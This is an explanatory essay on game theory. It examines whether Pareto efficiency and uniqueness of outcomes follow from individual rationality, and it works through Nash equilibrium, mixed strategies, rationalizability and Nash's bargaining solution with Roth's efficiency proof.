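# Pareto efficiency and uniqueness as requirements on rational solutions of games

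## What do Pareto efficiency and uniqueness mean for the solution of a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on the choices of several people. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can assign a probability to rain and pick whatever does best on average. A shopkeeper setting a price against a rival has a harder problem, because the best price depends on the rival's price, and the rival faces the same problem. Colman (2008) notes in *Game theory* that ordinary decision theory cannot prescribe a rational choice here, because a player cannot maximise expected utility (the average payoff, weighted by probability) without knowing how the others will act.

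The solution of a game is the combination of choices, or the few combinations, that rational players may end up with. Game theorists often require it to be Pareto efficient, which means roughly that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. They often also want it to be unique, so that it determines what each player gets. The mathematician Gabriel Frahm, in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2018), calls both "typical requirements". A Nash equilibrium, the solution that economists use most, need not be Pareto efficient or unique.

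### Games and Nash equilibrium

A normal-form game consists of the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each gets from every strategy profile, which is a combination of one strategy per player. The payoffs from a profile are its outcome. Players choose without knowing each other's choices. A two-player game with a few strategies can be written as a table in which player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

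The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects separately, and each can deny the crime or confess. In Frahm's version, each serves one year if both deny and four years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Each suspect's payoff is the number of years they serve, with a minus sign.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Deny | Confess |
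|---|---|---|
| Deny | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Confess | 0, −5 | −4, −4 |

For now, only the order of a player's payoffs matters. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, points out that payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences over three outcomes as payoffs of 100, 0 and −2. The game therefore does not depend on the story about prisoners. In Osborne's example, two firms each earn $1,000 if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a low one. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns $1,200 and the other loses $200. Each firm ranks the four outcomes as the suspects do, so the game is the same.

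A solution concept is a rule that assigns to each game the profiles that rational players may be expected to choose. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, treats it formally as a map from games to non-empty sets of profiles. (A rule that picked every profile in every game would qualify, so the interest lies in what a rule leaves out.) Most solution concepts start from the idea of a best response: a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff when the others' strategies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff and $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. Then $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every strategy $s_i$ open to that player,

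$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*).$$

John Nash called this an "equilibrium point" in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) and meant it for situations in which each participant acts independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

One can find the equilibria in a small table by checking each cell for a player who would gain by switching alone. If there is no such player, the cell is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, either suspect at Deny/Deny gains by confessing, which means no prison instead of one year. At Deny/Confess and Confess/Deny, the denier gains by confessing, which means four years instead of five. Confess/Confess is the only equilibrium, because a suspect who switches alone there gets five years instead of four.

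Both suspects would prefer Deny/Deny, but the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't account for this because it considers only changes by one player at a time. More generally, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) note in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that Nash equilibrium outcomes are stable against deviations by individuals, and that the concept leaves aside any instability that might arise if groups acted together.

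### Mixed strategies

Some games have no equilibrium of this simple kind. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

| Matching pennies | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell one player has lost and would have won by switching. So no cell is an equilibrium.

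The standard remedy is to let players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's original strategies, which theorists then call pure strategies. One can read it as a deliberate throw of the dice, or as the other players' uncertainty about what this player will do; van Damme mentions both. Osborne and Rubinstein prefer to think of a large population in which different people choose differently. The mathematics is the same on each reading. A player's payoff from a profile of mixed strategies is the expected payoff, which is the payoff in each cell multiplied by the probability of that cell and added up:

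$$u_i(s) = \sum_{a} \Big(\prod_{j} s_j(a_j)\Big)\, u_i(a).$$

Here $a$ runs over the profiles of pure strategies, and $s_j(a_j)$ is the probability that player $j$ chooses $a_j$. From this point on, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. A player with payoffs of 0, 2 and 3 prefers a sure 2 to an even chance of 0 or 3, but changing the 3 to a 5 reverses the preference.

Suppose player 2 in matching pennies chooses Left with probability $q$. Player 1's expected payoff is then $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ from Up and $1 - 2q$ from Down. If $q > \tfrac{1}{2}$, player 1 does best with Up, but player 2 does best against Up with Right, which would make $q = 0$, a contradiction. If $q < \tfrac{1}{2}$, player 1 does best with Down, but player 2 does best against Down with Left, which would make $q = 1$, also a contradiction. So $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ in any equilibrium. Player 2 will mix only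 if Left and Right give the same expected payoff, which by the same arithmetic requires player 1 to choose Up with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Matching pennies therefore has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which is mixed and gives each player an expected payoff of 0.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The theorem does not limit how many equilibria a game can have or establish whether any of them is good for the players.

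### Pareto efficiency

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome in the set considered is better for at least one player and no worse for the rest. Formally, a profile $s$ in a set $S$ gives a Pareto-efficient outcome if $S$ contains no profile $s'$ with $u_i(s') \ge u_i(s)$ for every player $i$ and $u_j(s') > u_j(s)$ for at least one player $j$. This strong form is the usual one. Weak Pareto efficiency requires only that no outcome in the set is better for every player.

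Weak and strong efficiency can differ when a player gets the same payoff from two outcomes. Nash's paper includes a game in which each player's choice decides only whether the other player gets 1 or 0, so the possible outcomes are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The outcome (1, 0) is weakly efficient because player 1 already gets the highest possible payoff, so no other outcome makes both players better off. It is not strongly efficient, because (1, 1) makes player 2 better off without making player 1 worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, both suspects strictly prefer Deny/Deny to the equilibrium, Confess/Confess, so the equilibrium is neither weakly nor strongly efficient.

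Whether an outcome is efficient depends on the set of outcomes considered. Among all four cells of the prisoner's dilemma, Confess/Confess is inefficient. But if Deny/Deny cannot occur, Confess/Confess is efficient, because it gives each player four years in prison and each of the two other cells gives somebody five. It is also trivially efficient among the Nash equilibria, since it is the only one. Adding outcomes to a set can make an efficient outcome inefficient, but never the reverse, so the claim that rational players reach an efficient outcome means very little without a specified set. Frahm defines efficiency relative to the set of profiles that can actually occur, which may be much smaller than the set of all profiles in the table.

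Pareto efficiency is also a weak requirement. Deny/Confess is Pareto efficient among the four outcomes, though one suspect serves five years and the other none, because any change that helps the first hurts the second. The definition compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so it doesn't measure total payoff or fairness. In matching pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so every strategy profile is efficient, including the equilibrium, and the requirement rules none of them out.

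### A unique profile and a unique outcome

The simplest reading of "unique", that the solution contains a single profile, is too strict, because the number of profiles can depend on how the game is written down. Osborne and Rubinstein describe the children's game of odds or evens, in which each player shows between one and five fingers, one player wins if the sum is odd, and the other wins if it is even. All that matters is whether each number is odd or even. An analyst who gives each player two strategies, odd and even, gets matching pennies with the players' aims exchanged, which has a single equilibrium. An analyst who gives each player five strategies gets infinitely many equilibria, because any way of showing an odd number half the time will do. The players are in the same position in both versions, each with an equal chance of winning.

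Frahm therefore uses a weaker condition. A set of profiles is essentially unique if each player gets the same payoff in all of them, that is, if $u_i(s) = u_i(s')$ for every player $i$ and any two profiles $s$ and $s'$ in the set. The strategies themselves may differ. In 1951, Nash defined a player's upper value as the highest payoff the player gets in any equilibrium and the lower value as the lowest, and said that the player has a "value" when the two are equal. The equilibria of a game are essentially unique exactly when every player has a value.

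The weaker condition has a price, because a unique outcome does not always tell a player what to do. Take another example from Osborne and Rubinstein, in which two people want to meet at a stadium with a yellow, a blue and a green gate. Each gets 1 if they pick the same gate and 0 otherwise. There are three pure equilibria, one for each gate, and all of them pay (1, 1), so the pure equilibria are essentially unique. Yet one person may go to the yellow gate and the other to the blue gate, each following an equilibrium, and they miss each other. (With mixed strategies essential uniqueness fails too: if both choose a gate at random, that is an equilibrium, and it pays only one third each.)

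Nash addressed this problem with a separate condition, interchangeability, which requires that if any player swaps one equilibrium strategy for another, the result is still an equilibrium. Odds or evens meets this condition, but the stadium game does not. Interchangeable equilibria can still give a player different payoffs. In one of Nash's games, each player's choice affects only the other's payoff, so every profile is an equilibrium and interchangeability holds trivially, but a player's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1.

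### When a game has several equilibria

A solution concept satisfies the efficiency requirement in a game if every profile it selects is Pareto efficient, and the uniqueness requirement if the set it selects is essentially unique. Nash equilibrium can fail both requirements in the same game, even when the players have no conflict of interest.

| Win-win game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
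| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Up/Left is an equilibrium, since either player loses by leaving it. Up/Right is not, because player 2 gains by moving to Left, and neither is Down/Left, because player 1 gains by moving to Up. Down/Right is also an equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone still gets 0 and the definition requires only that nobody gain. Nash printed this game and called its bad equilibrium an example of "instability". The label seems fair, because Left becomes strictly better than Right if player 2 attaches any positive probability to Up. The same observation shows that the game has no further equilibria in mixed strategies. The game's two equilibria therefore have payoffs (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the second is inefficient.

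The battle of the sexes adds a conflict of interest. Two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 would prefer that they both go to a concert (Down, Right) and player 2 that they both go to a football match (Up, Left). If they end up apart, each would rather be at their own favourite event.

| Battle of the sexes | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

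Up/Left and Down/Right are equilibria, because a player who deviates alone from either one gets 1 or 0 instead of at least 2. In each of the other two cells, either player gains by switching. Both pure equilibria are Pareto efficient, since no other cell gives one player more without giving the other less. Uniqueness fails because the payoffs are (2, 3) in one and (3, 2) in the other. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses Up with probability ¼ and player 2 chooses Left with probability ¾. It gives both players the same expected payoff, 1.5, which is less than either would get for certain by giving way to the other. If the solution includes this equilibrium, it fails efficiency as well as uniqueness.

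Neither efficiency nor uniqueness implies the other. The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, which is inefficient, and the battle of the sexes has two pure equilibria, both efficient. Van Damme calls the multiplicity of equilibria a "serious problem" for anyone who treats Nash equilibrium as the recommendation of a theory of rationality. One natural response is to add a rule for choosing among equilibria. A rule that favors equilibria better for everyone would eliminate Down/Right in the win-win game. It would not settle the choice between football and the concert, and it would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

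The question is whether Pareto efficiency and uniqueness can be derived from each player's pursuit of the highest payoff, or whether a theory of rational play must add them as separate requirements. Nash thought that a rational prediction should be unique and made this a premise of his theory. Frahm argues that both properties follow from individual optimisation once the players know each other's responses.

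## Why should a theory of rational play settle on one outcome?

The case for uniqueness starts from a thought experiment that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory. They did not yet have a theory that told a rational player what to do, so they supposed that a complete and convincing one existed and that the players knew it, and asked what it could recommend. They were considering two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. They inferred that each player must assume that the opponent knows their strategy, since the opponent can work it out from the theory.

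### The indirect argument

Nash carried the argument over to games in general in a doctoral thesis of 1950. The passage, which van Damme quotes, relies on three principles. There should be only one rational prediction, it should be of use to the players, and knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. (In the article of 1951, Nash left this passage out and simply defined an equilibrium point.)

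These principles lead to Nash equilibrium. Suppose the theory recommends one strategy to each player, and call the resulting profile $s^*$. Player $i$ knows the theory and knows that the others are rational and will follow it, so player $i$ expects them to choose $s_{-i}^*$. A rational player chooses a best response to what they expect. If $s_i^*$ were not a best response to $s_{-i}^*$, player $i$ would choose something else, and the theory would be wrong about player $i$ because player $i$ knew it. So a theory that remains correct when every player knows it must assign each player a best response to the strategies it assigns to the others, which makes $s^*$ a Nash equilibrium.

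A theory that recommended Deny/Deny in the prisoner's dilemma would fail the test. A suspect who believed it would expect the other to deny, and would confess in order to go free.

Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, retells the argument and points out that it assumes any valid deduction about the game is common knowledge. This means that every player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The economist Michael Bacharach, who proved the result from formal axioms in 1987, called this assumption the transparency of reason.

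Uniqueness is needed so that player $i$ can form an expectation about what the others will do. If the theory allowed player 2 either of two strategies, player 1 could not identify a best response without a further belief about which one player 2 will choose, and the theory would not supply that belief. The argument also assumes strategic independence, meaning that the others would keep their strategies if player $i$ switched. Frahm's model drops this assumption.

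The argument proves that if a game has a unique rational solution, that solution is a Nash equilibrium. It doesn't prove that every game has a unique rational solution. Nor does it prove the converse. Bacharach pointed out that nobody had ruled out a game with exactly one equilibrium and no uniquely rational solution. Colman, who reports the point, thinks it makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where confessing is better whatever the other suspect does, so a separate argument leads to Confess/Confess. Matching pennies is a harder case. In its only equilibrium, both players randomise evenly. But against an opponent who randomises evenly, always choosing Up earns player 1 the same expected payoff as tossing a coin, so best response alone gives player 1 no reason to randomise.

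### The circle

In the battle of the sexes, the indirect argument leaves three candidates and does not determine which to choose. If the theory recommended the football match and both players knew this, both would go to it, and the same is true of the concert. Both recommendations are therefore self-enforcing, as is the mixed equilibrium. Nash began with the premise that the prediction is unique and arrived at a condition that several profiles may satisfy. To restore the premise, the theory has to pick one of these profiles on grounds that the players can reconstruct for themselves.

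Games like this are not rare. Van Damme cites a result of Gul and colleagues (1993) that a game with $k \ge 1$ pure equilibria has at least $2k - 1$ equilibria in all, provided there are no special coincidences among the payoffs, such as ties. A game with two pure equilibria, such as the battle of the sexes, therefore also has at least one mixed equilibrium.

One could let some conspicuous feature of the game decide the outcome. Colman discusses a game in which two people each choose heads or tails, and each gets 5 if they match and 0 otherwise. If both toss a coin, each expects 2.5. In informal experiments reported by the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960, 86 percent of participants chose heads. At that rate, two strangers both choose heads about three times in four, which is worth about 3.7 to each of them.

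The philosopher Margaret Gilbert denied that rationality explains this success. She argued that player 1 has no reason to choose heads just because it stands out, since choosing heads benefits player 1 only if player 2 chooses it too. Player 1 therefore needs a reason to expect heads from player 2, who in turn needs a reason to expect it from player 1. Colman accepts the argument but calls it hard to swallow.

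I think it is right about what follows from rationality alone, but it would be a mistake to conclude more.

A player who has seen Schelling's figures expects a payoff of 4.3 from heads and 0.7 from tails, so she should choose heads to maximise her expected payoff. But the figures are evidence about people, and no reasoning about the payoff table would have produced them.

### When several equilibria do no harm

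Nash dealt with the difficulty in 1951 by restricting the word "solution". He called a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if a player swaps one equilibrium strategy for another, the result is still an equilibrium. The solution of a solvable game is the whole set of its equilibria, and other games have no solution.

Nash proved that if a game has a solution of this kind and we list the strategies each player uses in some equilibrium, then every combination of listed strategies, one per player, is also an equilibrium. Players do not need to know which equilibrium the others have in mind, because any strategy on a player's own list is a best response to whatever the others pick from theirs. The indirect argument still works with lists in place of single recommendations, since players who know the lists have no reason to depart from them. All two-person zero-sum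 games are solvable, and in those games each player's payoff is also the same in every equilibrium.

That last property does not hold in general. In Nash's game where each choice affects only the other player's payoff, a theory that permits every choice is self-enforcing but leaves the payoffs open. In the stadium game, the pure equilibria fix the payoffs, but "go to a gate that belongs to an equilibrium" is useless advice. Deciding what to do requires interchangeability, while predicting what each player gets requires essential uniqueness. The indirect argument is about players who use the theory, so it supports interchangeability more directly than it supports a unique outcome.

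The battle of the sexes has neither property. Suppose player 1 follows the concert equilibrium and chooses Down, while player 2 follows the football equilibrium and chooses Left. They spend the evening apart and get 1 each, though either pure equilibrium would have given both at least 2. If each instead defers to the other's taste, they play Up/Right and get 0 each, because they are again apart and each is at the event they like less.

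For unsolvable games Nash offered the sub-solution, a set of interchangeable equilibria that would stop being interchangeable if any other equilibrium were added. Every game has at least one. But the battle of the sexes has three, each consisting of a single equilibrium, so choosing among sub-solutions is the same problem as choosing among equilibria. Nash's own example has the same form. Its pure equilibria have payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the other two cells have payoffs (−1, −4) and (−4, −1). Nash classed the game as unsolvable but added that "empirical tests" showed a tendency toward the equilibrium with payoffs (1, 2). The article does not explain this tendency. One possible explanation is that a player who aims for that equilibrium can lose at most 1, while a player who aims for the other can lose 4.

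### Theories that allow several strategies

Van Damme works out what happens if we give up the uniqueness premise. Suppose the theory permits each player $i$ any strategy in a set $C_i$, which may have several members, and these sets are common knowledge. Player 1 then knows that player 2 will choose a strategy in $C_2$, so the probabilities player 1 assigns to player 2's strategies must be zero outside $C_2$. Van Damme allows every belief that meets this condition, arguing that players with a reason to exclude some strategy in $C_2$ could improve the theory by removing it.

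Write $B_i(C)$ for the strategies of player $i$ that are best responses to at least one allowed belief. If the theory permitted a strategy outside $B_i(C)$, the other players would know that a rational player $i$ would never choose it. A self-enforcing theory must therefore satisfy

$$C_i \subseteq B_i(C) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The largest sets that satisfy this condition consist of the rationalizable strategies, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced independently in 1984. To find them, one deletes every strategy that is never a best response, then repeats this with the strategies that remain until no more can be deleted. Every self-enforcing theory of this permissive kind allows only rationalizable strategies, and one such theory allows all of them.

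In some games this procedure delivers a unique prediction that nobody had to assume. Colman gives an example, here with the strategies relabelled.

| A game solved by deletion | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Right is better than Left for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so Left is never a best response and drops out. Against Right, player 1 gets 3 from Down and 0 from Up, so Up drops out as well. Only Down/Right remains. (It pays 3 each where Up/Left would have paid 6 each, so the prediction is unique and inefficient.)

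In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, every strategy is a best response to one of the other player's strategies. Up is a best response to Left and Down to Right, while Left is a best response to Up and Right to Down. No strategy is eliminated, so all four outcomes are rationalizable, including the two in which the players go to different events. Three permissive theories satisfy the condition above: one that permits only football, one that permits only the concert, and one that permits everything. The condition gives no reason to prefer any of them.

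One could strengthen this condition by also requiring the theory to permit every best response to an allowed belief, so that $B_i(C) \subseteq C_i$. Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull studied sets with this property in 1991. In the win-win game, a theory that permits only Down/Right meets the original condition but fails the stronger one, because Up does just as well as Down against Right. A theory that permits only Up/Left meets both. In the battle of the sexes, however, all three theories still pass. Van Damme also doubts the stronger requirement because it assumes that a rational player might choose any best response, and some best responses may be worse than others for other reasons.

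Suppose we also assume that a single profile of probabilities describes what every player believes about every other. By the same reasoning, each strategy with positive probability in that profile must then be a best response to it, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Getting from rationalizable strategies to equilibrium therefore requires an assumption about the players' beliefs in addition to their rationality.

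### What the players would have to know

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger made that assumption precise in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). They used the word "conjecture" for the probabilities a player assigns to the other players' strategies. In a two-player game, if each player knows the other's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

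In the two-player proof, player 2 knows player 1's conjecture about what player 2 will do, knows player 1's payoffs, and knows that player 1 will choose a best response to that conjecture. So player 2 gives positive probability only to those best responses. The same holds with the players reversed, so the two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, are best responses to each other. With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger needed stronger conditions, namely that the players' beliefs derive from a common prior and that the conjectures are common knowledge. Otherwise two players could hold different conjectures about a third.

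The two players who fail to coordinate in the battle of the sexes violate these conditions without being irrational. Player 1 chooses Down, expecting player 2 to choose Right, while player 2 chooses Left, expecting player 1 to choose Up. If player 2 had known what player 1 expected, player 2 would have foreseen Down and chosen Right. The players lack knowledge of each other's beliefs, which they would not gain by being better at maximising.

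The theorem is also about conjectures rather than choices. Suppose both players know that player 1 expects Left with probability ¾ and that player 2 expects Up with probability ¼. These conjectures form the mixed equilibrium. Each player is then indifferent between the two strategies, so any of the four cells may result. Players who satisfy all the conditions can therefore still fail to coordinate, unless each is certain what the other will do.

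The two-player theorem doesn't require common knowledge of rationality, which somewhat helps defenders of Nash equilibrium. But it assumes that the players know each other's conjectures. In Nash's thesis, that knowledge came from a unique theory that everyone can deduce. Without such a theory, the players must learn each other's conjectures some other way, such as from a convention, an announcement or experience of similar games.

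### Is indeterminacy a defect?

The principle of rational determinacy is the claim that every game has a uniquely rational solution. According to Colman, Nash assumed it tacitly in his early articles and made it the first of seven axioms in 1953. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten also accepted it and built a procedure that selects one equilibrium in every game. Bacharach objected that the principle remains unproved, and in 1991 Robert Sugden gave several more reasons to doubt it.

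Colman regards "systematic indeterminacy" as a fundamental weakness of classical game theory and describes the refinements of Nash equilibrium as palliatives. If the theory is meant to tell players how to maximise their payoffs, it fails when it can't select between heads and tails, especially since ordinary people do this easily. Yet Colman also calls rational determinacy a dubious assumption, so even a theory that always selected one equilibrium would be open to doubt as the solution.

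The natural reply to the complaint is that rationality doesn't contain the information needed to single out one outcome. A payoff table with two identical equilibria gives no ground for choosing either, and Colman agrees that without shared labels the players could do no better than chance. On this view, a theory that permits both choices describes the situation correctly. The reply works well for heads or tails, but it is weaker when a theory permits every choice in a game that people find easy. Such a theory is little use as advice or prediction, and a proponent has to say which further facts about the players would narrow the choice.

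In *Beyond rationality*, a response to commentators, Colman (2003) looks for those facts in psychology, using formal theories that assume kinds of reasoning other than individual maximisation. Colman concedes that having several such theories creates a "second-order indeterminacy" about which of them applies, and thinks this is unavoidable. If it is, the demand for a single answer remains unmet, because it is still indeterminate which theory applies.

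One can also defend Nash equilibrium without requiring uniqueness. Van Damme reports a theorem of Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs (1996) that derives Nash equilibrium from three axioms. First, in a game with one player, the solution consists of all the choices that maximise that player's payoff. Second, if some players commit themselves to their part of a solution, the remaining players' part is a solution of the game that is left. Third, a profile is a solution of the whole game if every smaller group's part is a solution of the game left when the other players commit to theirs. Only the rule that selects all Nash equilibria satisfies these axioms. They exclude uniqueness in the battle of the sexes, because a rule that selected only football would break the third axiom, since the concert is each person's best choice once the other has committed to it. The axioms describe what is best given a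 commitment to a particular profile, but they don't explain how players come to expect that profile. Nash's thesis had another interpretation that doesn't require uniqueness, in which people play a game repeatedly and learn from experience, but it doesn't help someone who faces a game once.

In *What Is Rational about Nash Equilibria?* (2000), the philosopher Mathias Risse considered games played only once and concluded that the usual arguments for equilibrium as rational advice either fail or have a very limited scope. One objection relies on the transparency of the players' reasoning. Suppose two players expect an equilibrium, but both would gain if both left it. The first judges it reasonable to leave if the second does. The second works this out and leaves, knowing that the first would follow. Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so it gives them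 no reason to stay.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a defender of Nash equilibrium can argue against moving from Confess/Confess to Deny/Deny because each suspect would then do better to confess, and a transparent opponent would foresee this. The argument depends on strategic independence, since it assumes that each suspect can confess while the other continues to deny. This argument isn't available in the win-win game, where players who leave Down/Right together arrive at Up/Left, which is itself an equilibrium and gives both of them the highest payoff in the table.

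## Why should rational players reach a Pareto-efficient outcome?

Players who want to leave a bad equilibrium together need some way of acting together, and theorists who demand efficiency have had different ones in mind. Some assume that players can sign a contract that a court will enforce. They argue that such players would not sign an inefficient contract, because both would accept an amendment that made both better off. Others assume that players have no court but face several equilibria, and argue that rational players would expect the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Someone outside the game, such as an arbitrator or market designer, may also demand efficiency, because it would be hard to defend an outcome that all the players would exchange for another.

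These arguments depend on individual rationality to different degrees. Someone who signs a better contract gains if the other party signs too. In the case of a better equilibrium, a player gains from playing their part only if the other player does the same, so they need a reason to expect that. The arbitrator's preference for efficiency doesn't depend on whether the players are rational.

### Bargaining with binding agreements

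Nash studied enforceable agreements in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two people can agree on any point in a feasible set $S$, where a point $(x_1, x_2)$ lists the payoff to each. If they fail to agree, they get the disagreement point, which one can place at $(0, 0)$ because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. A bargaining solution is a rule $f$ that picks one point $f(S)$ from every feasible set. Nash required four things of it:

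- Scale invariance: if we multiply a player's payoffs by a positive constant, the payoff the rule gives that player is multiplied by the same constant.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the point the rule picked, the rule picks it again.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set treats the players alike, they get equal payoffs.
- Pareto efficiency: the rule never picks a point when another feasible point is better for both players.

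Exactly one rule, Nash's, satisfies all four. It picks the point at which both players gain and the product $x_1 x_2$ is as large as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the suspects can make a binding agreement and will both confess if they don't. Compared with both confessing, Deny/Deny saves each suspect three years, while a lone confession saves the confessor four years and adds one year to the other's sentence. Nash's rule therefore picks Deny/Deny.

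This theorem takes efficiency as an axiom, so it gives no reason to accept it. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) replaced the efficiency axiom with the requirement that each player get strictly more than at the disagreement point, and showed that Nash's rule is still the only one that satisfies the axioms. Roth calls efficiency a requirement of "collective rationality" and strict gain one of individual rationality, which theorists generally consider more elementary. Neither requirement implies the other. If two people can share 10 units, giving all 10 to player 1 is efficient but leaves player 2 no better off than under disagreement. Giving each of them 1 unit makes both better off but wastes 8.

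An example conveys most of the proof. Suppose the two people may share the 10 units in any way and may throw some away, and suppose a rule picks $(4, 4)$, which wastes 2. If the total is reduced to 8, $(4, 4)$ is still feasible, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to pick it again. But the new feasible set is the old one with both players' payoffs multiplied by 0.8, so scale invariance requires the rule to pick $(3.2, 3.2)$, which is a contradiction. A rule that had picked $(5, 5)$ would avoid the contradiction, because $(5, 5)$ is not feasible when the total is 8.

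For the general case, Roth considers only non-negative payoffs, which is harmless because the rule always picks a point where both players gain. Let $T$ contain every point of $S$ and also every non-negative point that some point of $S$ matches or exceeds for both players. Adding these inferior points leaves the efficient points as they were. Suppose that $f(T) = z$ and that $z$ is inefficient. Then $T$ contains another point $t$ with $t_1 \ge z_1$ and $t_2 \ge z_2$. Define

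$$a = \frac{z_1}{t_1}, \qquad b = \frac{z_2}{t_2}.$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are positive because both players gain at $z$. Neither exceeds 1, and at least one is below 1. Multiply player 1's payoffs in $T$ by $a$ and player 2's by $b$, and call the result $T'$. Every point of $T'$ lies in $T$, because $T$ already contains the inferior points that result from shrinking payoffs. $T'$ also contains $z$, because $z = (a t_1, b t_2)$. Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore gives $f(T') = z$, but scale invariance gives $f(T') = (a z_1, b z_2)$, which is a different point. This contradiction shows that $f(T)$ is efficient. It therefore belongs to $S$, so $f(S) = f(T)$ by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

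This argument establishes strong efficiency, although Nash's axiom requires only weak efficiency, and it works for any number of players. Strict gain is necessary because a rule that always chose disagreement would satisfy the other axioms. Its payoffs of zero would remain zero under rescaling, so rescaling would produce no contradiction.

The feasible set must also contain a point that is better for both players than disagreement, or strict gain would be impossible. It must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, so that a largest product exists. Nash and Roth also assume that it is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two feasible points is feasible. Players can ensure this by agreeing to a lottery between two agreements. Convexity makes the point with the largest product unique, but it is not needed for the contradiction between $z$ and $(a z_1, b z_2)$.

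### How much of this is individual rationality?

Strict gain is about individuals, since a person who gets nothing from an agreement has no reason to sign it. Scale invariance holds because the units of a utility scale are arbitrary. The doubtful premise is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which compares what happens in two different bargaining problems. Two players might always get 80 percent of what Nash's rule would give them, perhaps because they quarrel. They would violate independence of irrelevant alternatives but satisfy Roth's other conditions (scale invariance, symmetry and strict gain), and neither would do better by walking out. We can call them wasteful, but inconsistency across problems they may never face is a weak objection to either of them as an individual.

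The condition makes more sense for an arbitrator, because someone who decides many cases can be expected to decide them consistently. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, suggest reading a bargaining solution as an arbitrator's rule of choice. On that reading, Roth's theorem shows that an arbitrator who wants both parties to gain, and who accepts the two consistency conditions, cannot recommend a Pareto-inefficient outcome.

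Even arbitrators have grounds to resist independence, however. Suppose two people can share 10 units and the arbitrator picks $(5, 5)$. Then a new law caps player 2's payoff at 5. The rule must still pick $(5, 5)$, although the best that player 2 could hope for has fallen by half and player 1's prospects are unchanged. William Thomson asked why a compromise should be prevented from moving against someone when the change in the feasible set is skewed against them. (In the example with the total reduced to 8, both players' prospects shrink by the same proportion, so this objection has little force against that step.)

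Nakada and Nakamura object to another implication, which arises when a rule may pick several outcomes. Suppose an arbitrator cannot rank an equal outcome against an unequal one with a higher total, and accepts both. Then a new outcome becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one but has a lower total than the unequal one. It seems natural to accept the new outcome and the unequal one and drop the old equal one. But this violates the usual version of independence for such rules, which requires the old equal outcome to remain acceptable if the unequal one does.

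They replace the condition with weaker ones, drop the requirement that feasible sets be convex, and keep efficiency, scale invariance and a continuity condition as axioms. This allows a family of rules, ranging from versions of Nash's rule that weight the players' payoffs to a rule that accepts every weakly efficient outcome. So weaker consistency is compatible with efficiency, at least when efficiency is assumed, but it may no longer determine what each player gets.

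Strengthening scale invariance to require that a rule depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes is more damaging. Suppose two people divide 100 dollars, player 1's utility is the amount received, and player 2's is its square root. If player 1 gets $x$, the product of utilities is $x\sqrt{100 - x}$, which is largest when $x$ is about 67. If player 2's utility were also the amount received, Nash's rule would split the money equally, even though player 2 ranks the divisions in the same order in both cases. Zhang and Zhang (2008), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, recall Lloyd Shapley's 1969 result that, in this framework, no rule for two people can depend on rankings alone and also guarantee both a strict gain.

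### Choosing the better equilibrium

Without enforceable agreements, players can only settle on an equilibrium, which may not be a good one. Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) relies on payoff dominance, the principle that players choose an equilibrium if it is better for all of them than every other equilibrium. This principle is one part of the book's procedure for selecting a single equilibrium in every game.

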